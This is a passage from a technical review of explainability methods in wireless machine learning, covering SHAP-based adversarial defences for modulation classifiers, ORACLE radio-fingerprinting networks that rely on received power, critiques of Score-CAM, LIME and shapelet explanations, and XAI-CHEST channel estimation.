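Learned selection has done better elsewhere. In *Ensemble Wrapper Subsampling for Deep Modulation Classification* (2020), it beat regular, random and magnitude-based selection at every SNR, though without attacks. In *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor*, Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) found that a ResNet's ranking was the most robust of five selection rules under attack on a more realistic simulated dataset. At 16 dB, an attack reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 91.3% with all samples and from 94.2% to 91.06% with half of them. The drop was smaller with half the samples mostly because accuracy started lower. A SHAP ranking might still beat regular spacing in the Nanjing experiments, and one more run at each attack strength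 would have given a first answer.

A defence can also remove weak frequencies instead of samples, which doesn't require SHAP. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, found that most of the signal energy in RadioML2016.10a lies at low frequencies, while the disturbances spread over a much wider range. Training a classifier on low-pass filtered signals increased accuracy under FGSM and PGD by 20% on average. The networks and attack strengths differ from those in the SHAP experiments, so the results don't establish which defence is better, but they show that a gain of this size doesn't require an explanation method. The filter was poorly suited to AM-SSB signals, removing nearly 90% of their power, probably because their spectrum lies on one side of the carrier.

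### An attacker who knows the defence

In both SHAP papers, the attack disturbs the full recording before the defence deletes samples. Neither paper tests an attacker who knows which positions are deleted and calculates a disturbance for the fine-tuned network. Such an attacker could concentrate on the remaining samples. In Yi and El Gamal's experiment, an attacker who knew which samples the classifier used lowered its accuracy from 52.1% to 34.9%, even when the samples were regularly spaced. SHAP-AFT's gains could shrink similarly. Zhang and colleagues warn that most heuristic defences fail against adaptive attacks. They instead combine their filter with a form of random smoothing that guarantees, with high probability, that no disturbance below a certain energy will change the classifier's answer.

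The defence's reliance on labelled recordings is another weakness. Dong and colleagues assume that the transmitter sends some signals of known modulation and that these suffer the same attack as the rest. A regulator monitoring an unknown transmitter would not have these labelled signals. Even if the transmitter cooperates, an attacker who recognises the labelled signals could leave them undisturbed, and the defence would then choose its positions from signals that don't show the attack's effects. The number of labelled signals matters less. With 40 instead of 330, accuracy was almost the same up to an attack strength of 0.075 and about 8.7% lower at 0.1.

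## Radio fingerprinting: a model that recognised devices by their power

Radio fingerprinting identifies transmitters by the manufacturing flaws in their circuits, which are much harder for an attacker to copy than a network address. Neural networks have done this in the laboratory with nearly 100% accuracy, but a network can score that well without learning anything about the flaws if the recordings differ in some simpler way. One well-known network, ORACLE, depended heavily on received power, which changes whenever a device moves.

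### The flaws that identify a transmitter

A transmitter handles $I$ and $Q$ in two parallel circuits that never match perfectly. Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (2018), in *ORACLE*, describe the resulting I/Q imbalance by

$$s_d = \mu s + \nu \bar s, \qquad \mu = \cos\tfrac{\theta}{2} + j\alpha\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}, \qquad \nu = \alpha\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2} - j\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2},$$

where $s$ is the intended signal, $\bar s$ its complex conjugate, $\alpha$ the relative difference in gain between the circuits, and $\theta$ the error in the 90° angle that should separate them. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\theta = 0$, $I$ grows by 1% and $Q$ shrinks by 1%. The QPSK point $0.707 + 0.707j$ moves to $0.714 + 0.700j$, and the square of four points becomes a very slightly flattened rectangle. In the spectrum, the term with $\bar s$ adds a faint mirror image of the signal on the other side of the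 carrier frequency, in this case 40 dB weaker than the signal.

Another flaw, DC offset, occurs when the carrier wave leaks into the output. It shifts the whole constellation to one side and produces a spike at the centre of the spectrum. Phase noise, or jitter in the oscillator, smears the points along arcs. The power amplifier compresses the largest amplitudes, which pulls the outer points of a 16QAM grid inwards. The carrier frequency offset is also characteristic of a device, but it depends on the receiver's oscillator as well. Sankhe and colleagues concentrated on I/Q imbalance and DC offset because neither depends on the surroundings or on a particular pair of transmitter and receiver.

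### Preamble, payload and address

Every Wi-Fi packet in a given format opens with the same preamble, so differences between two devices' preambles at the receiver must come from the transmitters, the channel, the receiver or noise, not from the data. In *Cross-domain, Scalable, and Interpretable RF Device Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and Mao therefore extract the preamble and train their network on that alone. This also keeps users' data out of the system.

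The payload is usually much longer, and its amplitude varies more, so its peaks show more of the amplifier's distortion. But its content changes from packet to packet, and the network has to learn to ignore those changes.

A network that relied on the sender's address, which is also in the payload, would accept any impostor who copied it. Dataset designers prevent networks from relying on the address by giving every device the same one. The ORACLE radios sent random payloads with identical address fields. The transmitters in UCLA's *WiSig* dataset sent random bytes with the same false hardware and internet addresses. In a dataset from Oregon State University (2024), all devices repeated the same packet, including its false address.

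This removes the address as a cue but leaves everything else that differs between recordings. UCLA recorded its transmitters one at a time, for about half a second each. A network trained on only a few short recordings of each device can learn to recognise the recording conditions instead of the device.

### What ORACLE learned from raw samples

The ORACLE recordings capture sixteen radios of one high-end model, the USRP X310, using a single fixed receiver. The released version covers distances from 2 to 62 feet in steps of 6 feet, according to Genesys Lab's *Datasets for RF Fingerprinting of Bit-similar USRP X310 Radios*. The original network has two convolutional layers with 50 filters each, followed by two fully connected layers, and classifies slices of 128 I/Q samples.

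Sankhe and colleagues identified the sixteen radios with 98.6% accuracy. With the same equipment in a different location, accuracy was 87.1%, and the network tended to confuse radios whose signals had passed through similar channels. They concluded that a network trained on raw samples uses the channel to tell devices apart. Results were unpredictable when they tested a trained network on recordings from another time or place.

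To handle changing channels, they trained instead on demodulated symbols, from which the receiver has removed most of the channel's effect. They also gave each radio a deliberate flaw, such as a particular level of I/Q imbalance, and identified the sixteen radios with more than 99.5% accuracy in two locations. Without the deliberate flaws, the same kind of classifier reached only 36%, compared with about 6% for guessing. Much of the original 98.6% accuracy therefore probably came from the channel, although demodulation may also remove some traces of the hardware, including most of the frequency offset.

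### Disturbing the input

Trudeau and Chowdhury (2025), in *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications*, examined a later version of the ORACLE network with a toolkit they call AURA. They used the first six radios and 1,000 random slices from each, taken across all distances. The network identified 99.7% of the slices correctly. They then disturbed the slices in several ways, without retraining the network:

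| Disturbance | Setting | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation | Any angle | Very small |
| Frequency offset | Up to 500 Hz either way | Very small |
| I/Q imbalance | Gain factor 1.02, phase error 3° | Very small |
| Added noise | SNR lowered by 10 to 50 dB | Large when severe |
| Path loss | Distances up to 10 metres | Large |
| Replacement by noise | Same average power as the signal | Large |

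The frequency test was very mild. Sankhe and colleagues give a sampling rate of 5 million samples per second, so a slice lasts 25.6 microseconds. An offset of 500 Hz turns the phase by less than 5° during a slice. Zhao and colleagues give a rate of 20 million for the same dataset, which would make the turn about 1°. Wi-Fi allows each oscillator an error of roughly 20 parts per million, or 49,000 Hz at the frequency of these recordings. The test can't show how the network handles offsets of that size, or whether it uses the offset to recognise devices.

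Accuracy should fall when noise replaces the signal, because the slice no longer contains anything from the device. The path-loss test is more informative because it changes only the amplitude. It multiplies all samples by the same number, which preserves the SNR and every trace of the hardware. A network that ignored absolute amplitude would give the same answer as before.

The scaling was severe, though. As printed, the formula divides the amplitude by the square of the distance, so the power at 10 metres is 40 dB lower than at 1 metre, compared with 20 dB lower in free space. Almost any network that receives unscaled inputs might fail if their amplitude fell to a hundredth. The test therefore shows that the network is sensitive to amplitude, but not that it recognises particular devices by their power.

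### Score-CAM over time

Trudeau and Chowdhury next drew heat maps with Score-CAM, a class activation method that replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with masking. For an input $x$, the method takes the feature maps $A_k$ of a chosen layer, stretches each to the length of the input and rescales it to serve as a mask $M_k$. It multiplies the input by each mask and records the score $f_c$ of the class it wants to explain:

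$$S_k = f_c(M_k \odot x) - f_c(x_b), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_m \exp(S_m)}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big).$$

Here $x_b$ is a baseline input and $L$ is the finished map. A feature map gets a large weight $\alpha_k$ if the parts of the signal where it is active are enough to give the class a high score. With two feature maps and scores of 5 and 2, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so a single feature map can determine nearly all of $L$. The baseline has no effect on the weights, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves them unchanged.

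Trudeau and Chowdhury chose Score-CAM because it needs no gradients, which can vanish or saturate, and because its maps stayed stable under small changes to the input. They considered SHAP but thought it required too much computation for dense time series.

The masks cause a problem if the network is sensitive to power. A mask that keeps half the samples and sets the rest to zero halves the average power of the slice. The class score may then fall because the slice is weaker, even if the missing samples contained nothing useful for identifying the device. Scaling each masked slice back to its original power would separate the effect of lower power from the effect of losing those samples, but the published steps don't include this.

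### A frequency map that cannot come from the printed formula

For the frequency version, Trudeau and Chowdhury compute the Fourier transform of the slice, remove one frequency bin at a time, transform the result back into a signal and run the network on it. If $x_{(k)}$ is the slice without bin $k$, the printed steps are

$$S_k = |f_c(x_b) - f_c(x_{(k)})|, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_m \exp(S_m)}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big).$$

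The index $k$ now counts frequency bins in the weights $\alpha_k$, but it still counts the layer's feature maps in $A_k$. A slice of 128 samples has 128 bins, so if the layer has 50 feature maps, 78 weights have no map to multiply. Even if the numbers matched, bin 17 would have no connection with feature map 17, and the sum would still be a map over time. The last step, as printed, therefore can't produce a frequency map. The obvious correction is to plot $S_k$ or $\alpha_k$ directly against frequency, and Trudeau and Chowdhury may have done something like this for their figures.

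The baseline also matters in this version because of the absolute value. Suppose the full slice scores 10 and silence scores 0. Removing an important bin lowers the score to 4, and removing an unimportant one lowers it to 9.9. If the baseline is the full slice, the two bins get values of 6 and 0.1, as they should. If it is silence, they get 4 and 9.9, and the unimportant bin appears to matter more. The printed algorithm doesn't define the baseline, but the text refers to a drop in the score, which suggests that it is the full slice.

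The published frequency map highlights the band that the packet occupies but not neighbouring frequencies that contain only noise. Trudeau and Chowdhury take this as a sign that the network doesn't rely on background noise outside the band.

### Bright where the signal is strong

The time maps look equally sensible, staying dark in the noise before a packet and lighting up when the packet begins. Trudeau and Chowdhury count this as evidence that their method works, but a map could look like this whatever the network had learned.

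A convolution is linear, so a stretch of signal with a tenth of the amplitude produces responses a tenth as large, apart from the layer's constant terms. Most networks then set negative responses to zero. Since the weights $\alpha_k$ are always positive, Score-CAM adds up non-negative values that grow with the signal's amplitude. Weak noise therefore appears dark and a strong packet appears bright, even in parts that the later layers don't use.

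Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove a result of this kind for Grad-CAM. They consider an untrained image network with one convolutional layer and cut the connections from the lower half of its feature maps, so that this half can't influence the output. If the layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at a position in the invisible half is still at least

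$$C\,\|m\|_2,$$

where $m$ is the patch of the image under that position and $C$ is a positive constant. For I/Q samples, the square of $\|m\|_2$ would be the energy of the patch. They also trained a larger network that could not see the bottom 24% of each photograph, and class activation maps still marked objects there. The cause is that one weight applies to an entire feature map, including regions that the later layers ignore. Score-CAM has the same design.

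*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) found a related problem in other attribution methods. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the first version used the shortcut, since their area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

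The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. Watermarked areas received about twice the average importance in all three versions, including the one whose networks were trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or a meaningless addition during training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar pictures.

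Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The images contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but some methods, including Gradient SHAP, now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without the watermark. The importance these methods assigned evidently depended largely on the size of the input numbers, and in a radio recording, large numbers mean high power.

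These experiments used photographs and didn't include Score-CAM, so they don't prove that AURA's maps are wrong. They do suggest two simple controls: plotting each sample's power next to the map, and redrawing the map for a network with random weights. If all three pictures look alike, the map contains little information about what the network learned.

### The weak response to the preamble

The maps also showed a relatively weak response to the preamble. Trudeau and Chowdhury attribute this to the preamble's lower power and see it as further evidence that the network depends on power. But because of how Score-CAM works, a network that used the preamble fully could yield the same map if the preamble was weaker in these recordings.

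The standard gives the preamble about the same average power as the payload. The first half of the preamble uses only 12 of the 52 active subcarriers, but each is correspondingly stronger. The preamble's peaks are lower than the payload's, though, and the map may reflect this difference. The network may also rely more on the payload because the amplifier distorts strong peaks the most. A network that had learned to recognise amplifiers would rely on the same high-power stretches as one that measured power.

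Training is another possible explanation. The preamble lasts 16 microseconds, about 3% of a 500-microsecond packet, so a network trained on random slices rarely sees it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a similar convolutional network on ORACLE preambles alone, it reached 95% at the distances used in training, compared with 91% for a network trained on unselected slices. The preamble therefore contains enough information to tell the radios apart under familiar conditions, although some of that information may again come from the channel.

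### Noise with the power of device 0

Trudeau and Chowdhury also replaced part of a recording from device 3 with random noise and looked at the network's predictions. This test does not depend on how a map assigns importance.

When the noise was much weaker than the signal, the network did not identify it as device 3. When the noise had the same average power as the signal, the network still rarely identified it as device 3, but the map lit up. Trudeau and Chowdhury therefore suspected that the network had learned specific power levels. When they gave the noise the power of device 0, the network identified it as device 0. They confirmed this with 100 randomly chosen inputs. According to the abstract, the network accepted noise as a legitimate signal in 99.7% of cases.

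This is much stronger evidence than the maps. The noise contained no preamble, modulation or hardware flaw, so the network can't have recognised device 0 by any of them. However, a few other explanations are still possible.

A classifier with six possible outputs must give one of them even for noise, so device 0 could be its default. The same researchers found such a default in T-PRIME, a transformer that identifies Wi-Fi standards. It assigned noise to class 0 at every power level they tried. For ORACLE, they state that imitating the power of any device made the network identify that device. This would rule out a default, but the confusion matrix they published covers only device 0. The test with average power is also hard to interpret without knowing which average was used. The network should have output device 3 if the average was that device's own, but the result is unsurprising if the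 average was taken over all the devices.

They describe the test on 100 inputs in two ways. According to the text, they changed the power of the original slices to match device 0, but according to the figure caption, they replaced the slices with noise. Changing the power would be the more convincing experiment, because device 3's hardware flaws would still be present and the network would have ignored them.

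Power can hardly be the only cue the network uses. In free space, received power falls by about 30 dB between 2 and 62 feet. Six radios at eleven distances give 66 power levels, which are on average less than half a decibel apart. The average power of 128 noise-like samples varies by almost 0.4 dB by chance, so a network that used only power would often confuse neighbouring levels and could not reach 99.7%. The actual network probably combines power with the channel, the hardware or both. The phrase "the power of device 0" is also unclear, because received power changes across the eleven distances.

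Results from other distances are also consistent with a reliance on power. When Zhao and colleagues trained a convolutional network on some of the ORACLE distances and tested it on others, its accuracy fell from 91% to 7%. They attribute the drop to the effect of distance on signal strength. Moving a transmitter also changes how its signal reflects, so this experiment doesn't isolate power, but a network that had learned only hardware flaws should have been much more accurate.

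### A seventh class for noise

To fix the network, Trudeau and Chowdhury retrained it with a seventh class of pure noise at various power levels. The new network classified noise with the power of device 0 as noise, and misclassifications in this test fell below 1%.

This solves the problem of empty recordings, which a receiver will often encounter, but it doesn't show that the network has stopped using power to tell real devices apart. The network could first check whether a slice is noise and then choose among the six devices by power, as before. Scaling real transmissions from device 3 to the power of device 0 and running the repaired network on them would test this, but the paper reports no such test.

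Scaling every slice to the same energy before training would remove the shortcut more directly. O'Shea and West did this for their modulation dataset, and Trudeau and Chowdhury mention better normalisation as future work. A sharp drop in accuracy would then roughly indicate how much the network had depended on power. Removing the shortcut matters for security because attackers can also use explanations to learn which features are worth imitating.

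### Tolerance of I/Q imbalance

The network's tolerance of I/Q imbalance doesn't support Trudeau and Chowdhury's interpretation that it uses imbalance to identify devices, because a network that ignored imbalance would tolerate it perfectly. The same network also tolerated every phase rotation, which isn't evidence that it recognises devices by their phase.

If the network relied on imbalance, changing the imbalance should make it confuse devices, unless the change was too small to matter. The setting in the AURA test produces a mirror image about 31 dB weaker than the signal, whereas the deliberate flaws that Sankhe and colleagues considered for their sixteen radios produced mirror images 13.5 to 21 dB weaker.

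Trudeau and Chowdhury add that the network began to perform poorly when the imbalance became severe, which they attribute to the radios losing their distinguishing characteristics. Severe distortion would also harm a network that relied on other features, so this observation is inconclusive too.

The test also imitated a flaw in the receiver when it should have imitated one in the transmitter, because it added the imbalance to received samples, after the channel had rotated their phase. The channel would have rotated a transmitter's flaw along with the signal. The phase difference between the mirror image that the test added and the transmitter's own mirror image therefore changed with the rotation.

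The classifier in the ORACLE study did depend on imbalance. Sankhe and colleagues trained it on a single radio set to 32 different flaws, then assigned sixteen of these flaws to sixteen radios. The classifier recognised each radio by its flaw, and two radios with the same flaw produced nearly the same pattern. Swapping the flaws of two radios should therefore swap their predicted identities. Transmitting from device 3 with the imbalance of device 0, while keeping the power constant, could test the original network in a similar way.

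### Grad-CAM on spectrograms

In a 2025 experiment, other researchers used an image network called EfficientNet to identify 20 Wi-Fi devices from spectrograms, which are images of the signal, with 99% accuracy. Grad-CAM maps highlighted leaked power, the DC component at the centre of the spectrum and certain patterns of energy, which the researchers connected with the devices' fingerprints.

Such maps are much easier to read on a spectrogram than on a plot of $I$ and $Q$, because a DC offset always appears in the same place. However, the receiver's own DC offset appears at or very near the same frequency as the transmitter's, and a class activation map would highlight a strong spike in any case. Removing the centre frequency with a narrow filter would show whether the network needs it. Energy patterns raise the same doubt as the ORACLE maps, because they may reflect distance or transmit power.

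### Using explanations to train the network

Zhao and colleagues used an explanation method to improve a fingerprinting network rather than to understand it. Their system compares each new signal with a prototype, the average representation of a few labelled examples of a device. It adapts to new devices or surroundings using five labelled examples of each device.

To get more out of these examples, they applied LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's responses, much as MASE did for modulation classifiers. They divided each recording of 256 samples into 16 segments and removed random sets of segments to estimate how much each segment mattered. They then kept the ten most important segments, set the other six to zero, and added the result to the training examples.

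In the hardest case, a network trained on the CORES dataset of ordinary Wi-Fi cards had to identify ORACLE radios from their preambles. Accuracy rose from 14.6% without adaptation to 55.3% with adaptation and LIME. Adding Gaussian noise to the examples instead of using LIME gave 51.1%, so most of this gain doesn't depend on the explanation. On new radios from the ORACLE preamble data, LIME slightly reduced accuracy compared with adaptation alone, in one case from 93.4% to 91.7%.

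The comparison with Gaussian noise doesn't show that LIME selected the right segments. To test that, Zhao and colleagues would have had to compare LIME's selection with ten segments kept at random. Setting six of the 16 segments to zero also lowers the average power by about 2 dB, so it gives the network examples of the same device at a different power. This alone might help a network that relies too much on power.

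### Shapelets and a control for masking

Two of the same researchers later built explanations into the network itself. In *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (2026), the network learns 13 short waveforms, or shapelets, each 8, 16 or 32 samples long. It slides each shapelet $S$ along the recording and computes its distance to every stretch $x_t$ of the same length:

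$$d_t = \|S - x_t\|_2.$$

A small distance means a good match and gives the shapelet a high activation. An engineer can then plot the shapelet over the stretch of signal it matched. Most shapelets on CORES match $I$, but this finding depends on the receiver's phase reference because of the phase rotation discussed earlier. For Bluetooth devices, the shapelets matched both $I$ and $Q$.

To test these explanations, the researchers masked the stretch of signal that matched the most active shapelet and compared the result with masking a random stretch of the same length. AURA's maps and the LIME experiment lack this kind of control. Masking the matched stretch reduced accuracy more on every dataset they tested, so the shapelets point to parts of the signal that the network relies on.

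But they explain only part of the network. A pretrained language model, GPT-2 by default, processes the same recording in parallel, and the final decision uses both results. The shapelet distance also depends on amplitude. If a stretch of the recording has exactly the shape of the shapelet but twice the amplitude, the distance is $\|S\|_2$ instead of zero. Unless the recordings are normalised first, the distance can therefore reflect a device's power as well as the shape of its waveform.

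The ORACLE results suggest that distance remains a problem. The shapelet network identified 71% of recordings at familiar distances but only 18% at new ones, compared with 7% for an ordinary ResNet and 22% for another method. The prototype network by Zhao and colleagues had reached 78% or more with labelled examples from the new distances, but reached only 8% without them. With five labelled examples per device, the shapelet network reached 84%.

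The researchers acknowledge that their shapelets show where a useful pattern occurs but not which hardware flaw caused it. Recordings with known flaws would help to identify the cause, and Genesys Lab offers a set with sixteen known levels of I/Q imbalance. If a shapelet captures imbalance, its activation should change with the imbalance level and stay much the same when only the power changes.

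## Channel estimation: finding the subcarriers a network needs

A channel estimator has to measure the channel, which a fingerprinting network should ignore. A Wi-Fi receiver can measure the channel factor $H_k$ directly only on the four pilot subcarriers and has to infer it on the 48 that carry data. A neural network can refine a rough estimate of all 52 values, and researchers have tried to find out which of these values it needs.

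The best-developed method, XAI-CHEST, trains a second network to add as much noise as possible to the first network's subcarrier inputs while keeping its channel estimates accurate. It usually picks out the pilot subcarriers, which in theory should matter most. Most of the other evidence comes from training new networks on the selected subcarriers, which reveals little about which subcarriers the original network used.

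### A first estimate from guessed symbols

Suppose a pilot carries the known symbol 1 and the receiver records $0.7 + 0.1j$. If there is no noise, the channel on that subcarrier is $0.7 + 0.1j$. On a data subcarrier, the receiver must first guess the symbol, using its channel estimate from the previous OFDM symbol. Say that estimate was 0.8, the channel has since changed to $0.7 + 0.1j$, and the transmitter sends the QPSK point $0.707 + 0.707j$. The receiver records $0.424 + 0.566j$ and divides by 0.8, which gives $0.530 + 0.707j$. The nearest QPSK point is the correct one, so dividing the recorded value by that point gives the new channel, $0.7 + 0.1j$.

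If noise had made the receiver choose the neighbouring point $-0.707 + 0.707j$, it would have computed $0.1 - 0.7j$, which is wrong by 90°. The error would also have affected the next guess. These mistakes are more common with 64QAM because its points are closer together.

In *Towards Explainable AI for Channel Estimation in Wireless Communications*, Gizzini, Medjahdi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for 802.11p, a version of Wi-Fi for vehicles. They simulated frames of 50 OFDM symbols with a Doppler frequency of 1,000 Hz, or a relative speed of about 180 km/h at 5.9 GHz. Over a 0.4-millisecond frame, the phase of a single path can turn by up to 144°, so an estimate from the preamble soon goes out of date.

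One of their two estimators, STA-FNN, smooths the guessed values before the network receives them. It averages each subcarrier with two neighbours on either side, then averages the result with the previous estimate. A small feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 15 neurons then corrects the remaining error. It takes the real and imaginary parts of the 52 values as 104 inputs and returns 104 outputs.

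Most explanation methods start from a class score, which these outputs do not include. Computing a gradient for every pair of input and output would give 10,816 numbers per OFDM symbol. A researcher therefore needs a single quantity that summarises the whole output, and XAI-CHEST uses the estimation error. Calculating this error requires the true channel, which a simulation provides.

### How much noise a subcarrier can bear

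XAI-CHEST adapts a method for medical images from *U-Noise* (Koker, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2021). To explain a network that outlines the pancreas in CT scans, *U-Noise* trained a second network to add noise wherever the outline could tolerate it. Pixels that tolerated little noise counted as important.

For channel estimation, the trained estimator $U$ stays frozen, and a second network $N$ with the same architecture receives the same first estimate $\hat h$. It outputs a noise weight $b_j$ between 0 and 1 for each of the 104 inputs. The estimator then runs on

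$$\hat h''_j = \hat h_j + b_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

so $b_j$ is the standard deviation of the noise on input $j$. The second network learns to minimise

$$\underbrace{\|h - U(\hat h'')\|^2}_{\text{estimation error}} \;-\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{104}\sum_{j=1}^{104}\log b_j}_{\text{amount of noise}},$$

averaged over the training data, where $h$ is the true channel. The first term keeps noise away from inputs that the estimator depends on. The second rewards noise everywhere else. Its cost is 2.3 for an input with $b_j = 0.1$, 0.7 at 0.5 and zero at 1, before multiplication by $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the terms.

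A linear estimator shows what the weights measure. Let $s_j$ be the sum of the squared coefficients with which input $j$ enters the outputs. Independent noise on that input raises the expected squared error by $b_j^2 s_j$, and the total is smallest at

$$b_j = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{208\,s_j}},$$

or at 1 if this value is larger. An input with twice the influence on the output therefore gets half the noise. For a nearly linear network, the noise weight is roughly an inverted gradient. Changing $\lambda$ moves all the weights together, so a weight of 0.1 has meaning only in comparison with the others.

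Gizzini and colleagues average the weights for the real and imaginary parts of each subcarrier because they noticed in training that the two weights were almost equal. We would expect this when the channel's phase is random, since the two parts are then interchangeable. Averaging also avoids the arbitrary split between $I$ and $Q$ that makes other attributions hard to interpret.

The last step classes subcarriers as relevant if their noise weights fall below a threshold. The 2023 paper sets this threshold by trial, at 0.3 for STA-FNN and 0.6 for TRFI-FNN, which starts from a more accurate first estimate. The extension, *Explainable AI for Enhancing Efficiency of DL-based Channel Estimation* by Gizzini, Medjahdi and colleagues (2024), instead searches thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8. For each one, they retrained the estimator on the relevant subcarriers alone and on the irrelevant ones alone. They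 kept the threshold with the lowest bit error rate, the share of bits the receiver gets wrong.

### Bit errors with fewer subcarriers

In the 2023 experiments, which used QPSK and two simulated urban channels, networks performed better with only the relevant subcarriers than with the full set. To reach a bit error rate of 1 in 10,000, STA-FNN needed 2 dB less signal power and TRFI-FNN needed 1 dB less. Networks trained on the irrelevant subcarriers did much worse, even though there were more of these subcarriers.

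The 2024 paper compares three modulations on two motorway channels. In one, the channel changes slowly from subcarrier to subcarrier, and in the other it changes quickly. Gizzini and colleagues trained STA-FNN at 40 dB and found the lowest bit error rates with these numbers of subcarriers, out of 52:

| Modulation | Slow change across subcarriers | Fast change across subcarriers |
|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 4 | 28 |
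| 16QAM | 4 | 20 |
| 64QAM | 4 | 11 |

The four subcarriers in the first column are the pilots. On the faster channel, the pilots alone performed about as well as all 52 subcarriers, and adding the other relevant ones improved the result. Every set of irrelevant subcarriers did worse than the full input on both channels.

The path delays offer a physical reason for the difference between the channels. At 802.11p's bandwidth of 10 MHz, samples are 100 nanoseconds apart. The paths of the slower channel arrive within about 300 nanoseconds, so four complex gains describe it almost completely:

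$$H_k = \sum_{l=0}^{3} h_l\, e^{-j2\pi kl/64}.$$

Four pilots give four equations for these four unknowns, which is enough if there is little noise. The faster channel has delays of up to 701 nanoseconds and needs eight gains, so the four pilots alone cannot determine it.

The decrease from QPSK to 64QAM has a different cause. Wrong guesses are more common for 64QAM, and Gizzini and colleagues conclude that the network makes little use of subcarriers whose first estimate is too noisy to help. The number of relevant subcarriers also fell from 28 to 16 when they replaced the first estimate in STA-FNN with the more accurate one in TRFI-FNN. In these experiments, relevance therefore depends on the preprocessing as well as the radio channel.

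Fewer inputs allow a smaller network. On the slower channel with QPSK, using only the pilots reduced the work from 7,520 to 4,640 floating-point operations. Cutting the network to a single hidden layer of 15 neurons lowered this to 3,620 and kept the lowest bit error rate. With 10 neurons, the network needed 2,480 and matched the original estimator, but with five it failed. About a quarter of the reduction from 7,520 to 3,620 comes from removing two hidden layers, which an engineer could also have tried with all 52 subcarriers. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether this part of the reduction required the explanation.

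### Pilots as a known answer

Researchers working on images or text usually have to construct cases where they know the right explanation. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), for example, alters words in reviews and reassigns labels so that only certain words predict the label. Pilots provide a similar case without changes to the data. The receiver knows their symbols, so their channel estimates contain no errors from guessing symbols, and a good estimator should rely on them. The network's input doesn't indicate which subcarriers are pilots.

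XAI-CHEST gave all four pilots the lowest noise weight, about 0.1, on both motorway channels and for all three modulations. A random ranking would put the four pilots first only once in 270,725 cases, so the mask contains real information. But this check covers only four subcarriers and doesn't show which of the other 48 the network uses. It also doesn't separate good methods from mediocre ones, since LIME and SHAP selected the pilots too in a later experiment with 64QAM.

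The pilots' weights also depend on conditions. When Gizzini and colleagues simulated a distorting power amplifier, only two pilots received the lowest weight. When they trained the estimator at 0 to 5 dB, the pilots' weight rose to 0.2 and the other weights spread over the whole range. These exceptions support the method, because an explanation should change when the network or its input does. If a network has failed to learn the value of pilots, they shouldn't stand out in its mask.

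Smoothing makes the pilots less distinct from their neighbours. According to the printed formula, STA averages the value at a pilot with those of four neighbours, so only a fifth of the smoothed value comes from the pilot itself. The pilot also contributes a fifth of the smoothed value at each of those neighbours. A low noise weight at a pilot's position therefore shows that the network depends on the smoothed value there, which mixes known symbols with guesses.

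### Why retraining answers a different question

Gizzini and colleagues support their selection mainly with bit error rates from newly trained networks. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and then retrains the network, so that it doesn't fail merely because the damaged inputs look unfamiliar. But the retrained network can learn to use the remaining inputs. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that tests with retraining are more an indicator of key features in the dataset, whereas deletion without retraining measures a particular model.

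If two neighbouring subcarriers have the same channel value, a network could copy the first and ignore the second. A new network trained on only the second would do equally well. An explanation that identified the second subcarrier as relevant would therefore pass the retraining test, even though the original network never used it.

The motorway channels come close to this case. With the path delays and strengths that Gizzini and colleagues list, the true channels on adjacent subcarriers have a correlation above 0.99, even on the faster channel. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under strong correlation no complete ranking of inputs can be both faithful and stable. Equally good models trained on slightly different samples may rely on different inputs from a correlated group.

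Correlation also affects the noise mask. If a linear network averages ten equal inputs, each has a coefficient of 0.1 and tolerates ten times as much noise as a single input with a coefficient of 1. A threshold could then classify all ten as irrelevant, although the network would fail without them. On the slower channel, most data subcarriers received a noise weight of 1. The network may not use them, or it may rely a little on each of many, and the mask would look much the same in either case.

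The improvement in bit error rate is a reason to doubt that the original network ignored the deleted subcarriers, because removing ignored inputs would have left its accuracy unchanged. The 2 dB gain suggests either that those inputs had been reducing accuracy or that a network with fewer inputs was easier to train. Additional inputs would never make an ideal estimator worse, though.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes explanations of why a model makes a prediction from those meant to discover relationships in the data. Retraining is a suitable test for an engineer designing a cheaper receiver, who needs to know which subcarriers are useful. But finding out why an existing receiver fails in a tunnel requires knowing which subcarriers its network uses.

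For that second purpose, the network has to stay fixed. Koker and colleagues set pixels to zero in the order given by their mask and ran the frozen network on the result. Zero would be a poor substitute on a subcarrier, because a very deep fade also brings the value close to zero. A simpler check for XAI-CHEST is to shuffle the learned noise weights among the subcarriers and measure the frozen estimator's error again. If the shuffled mask did no more harm than the original, the ranking would be worthless. Neither XAI-CHEST paper reports this comparison, although it would require no further training.

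### Pilots plus a random choice

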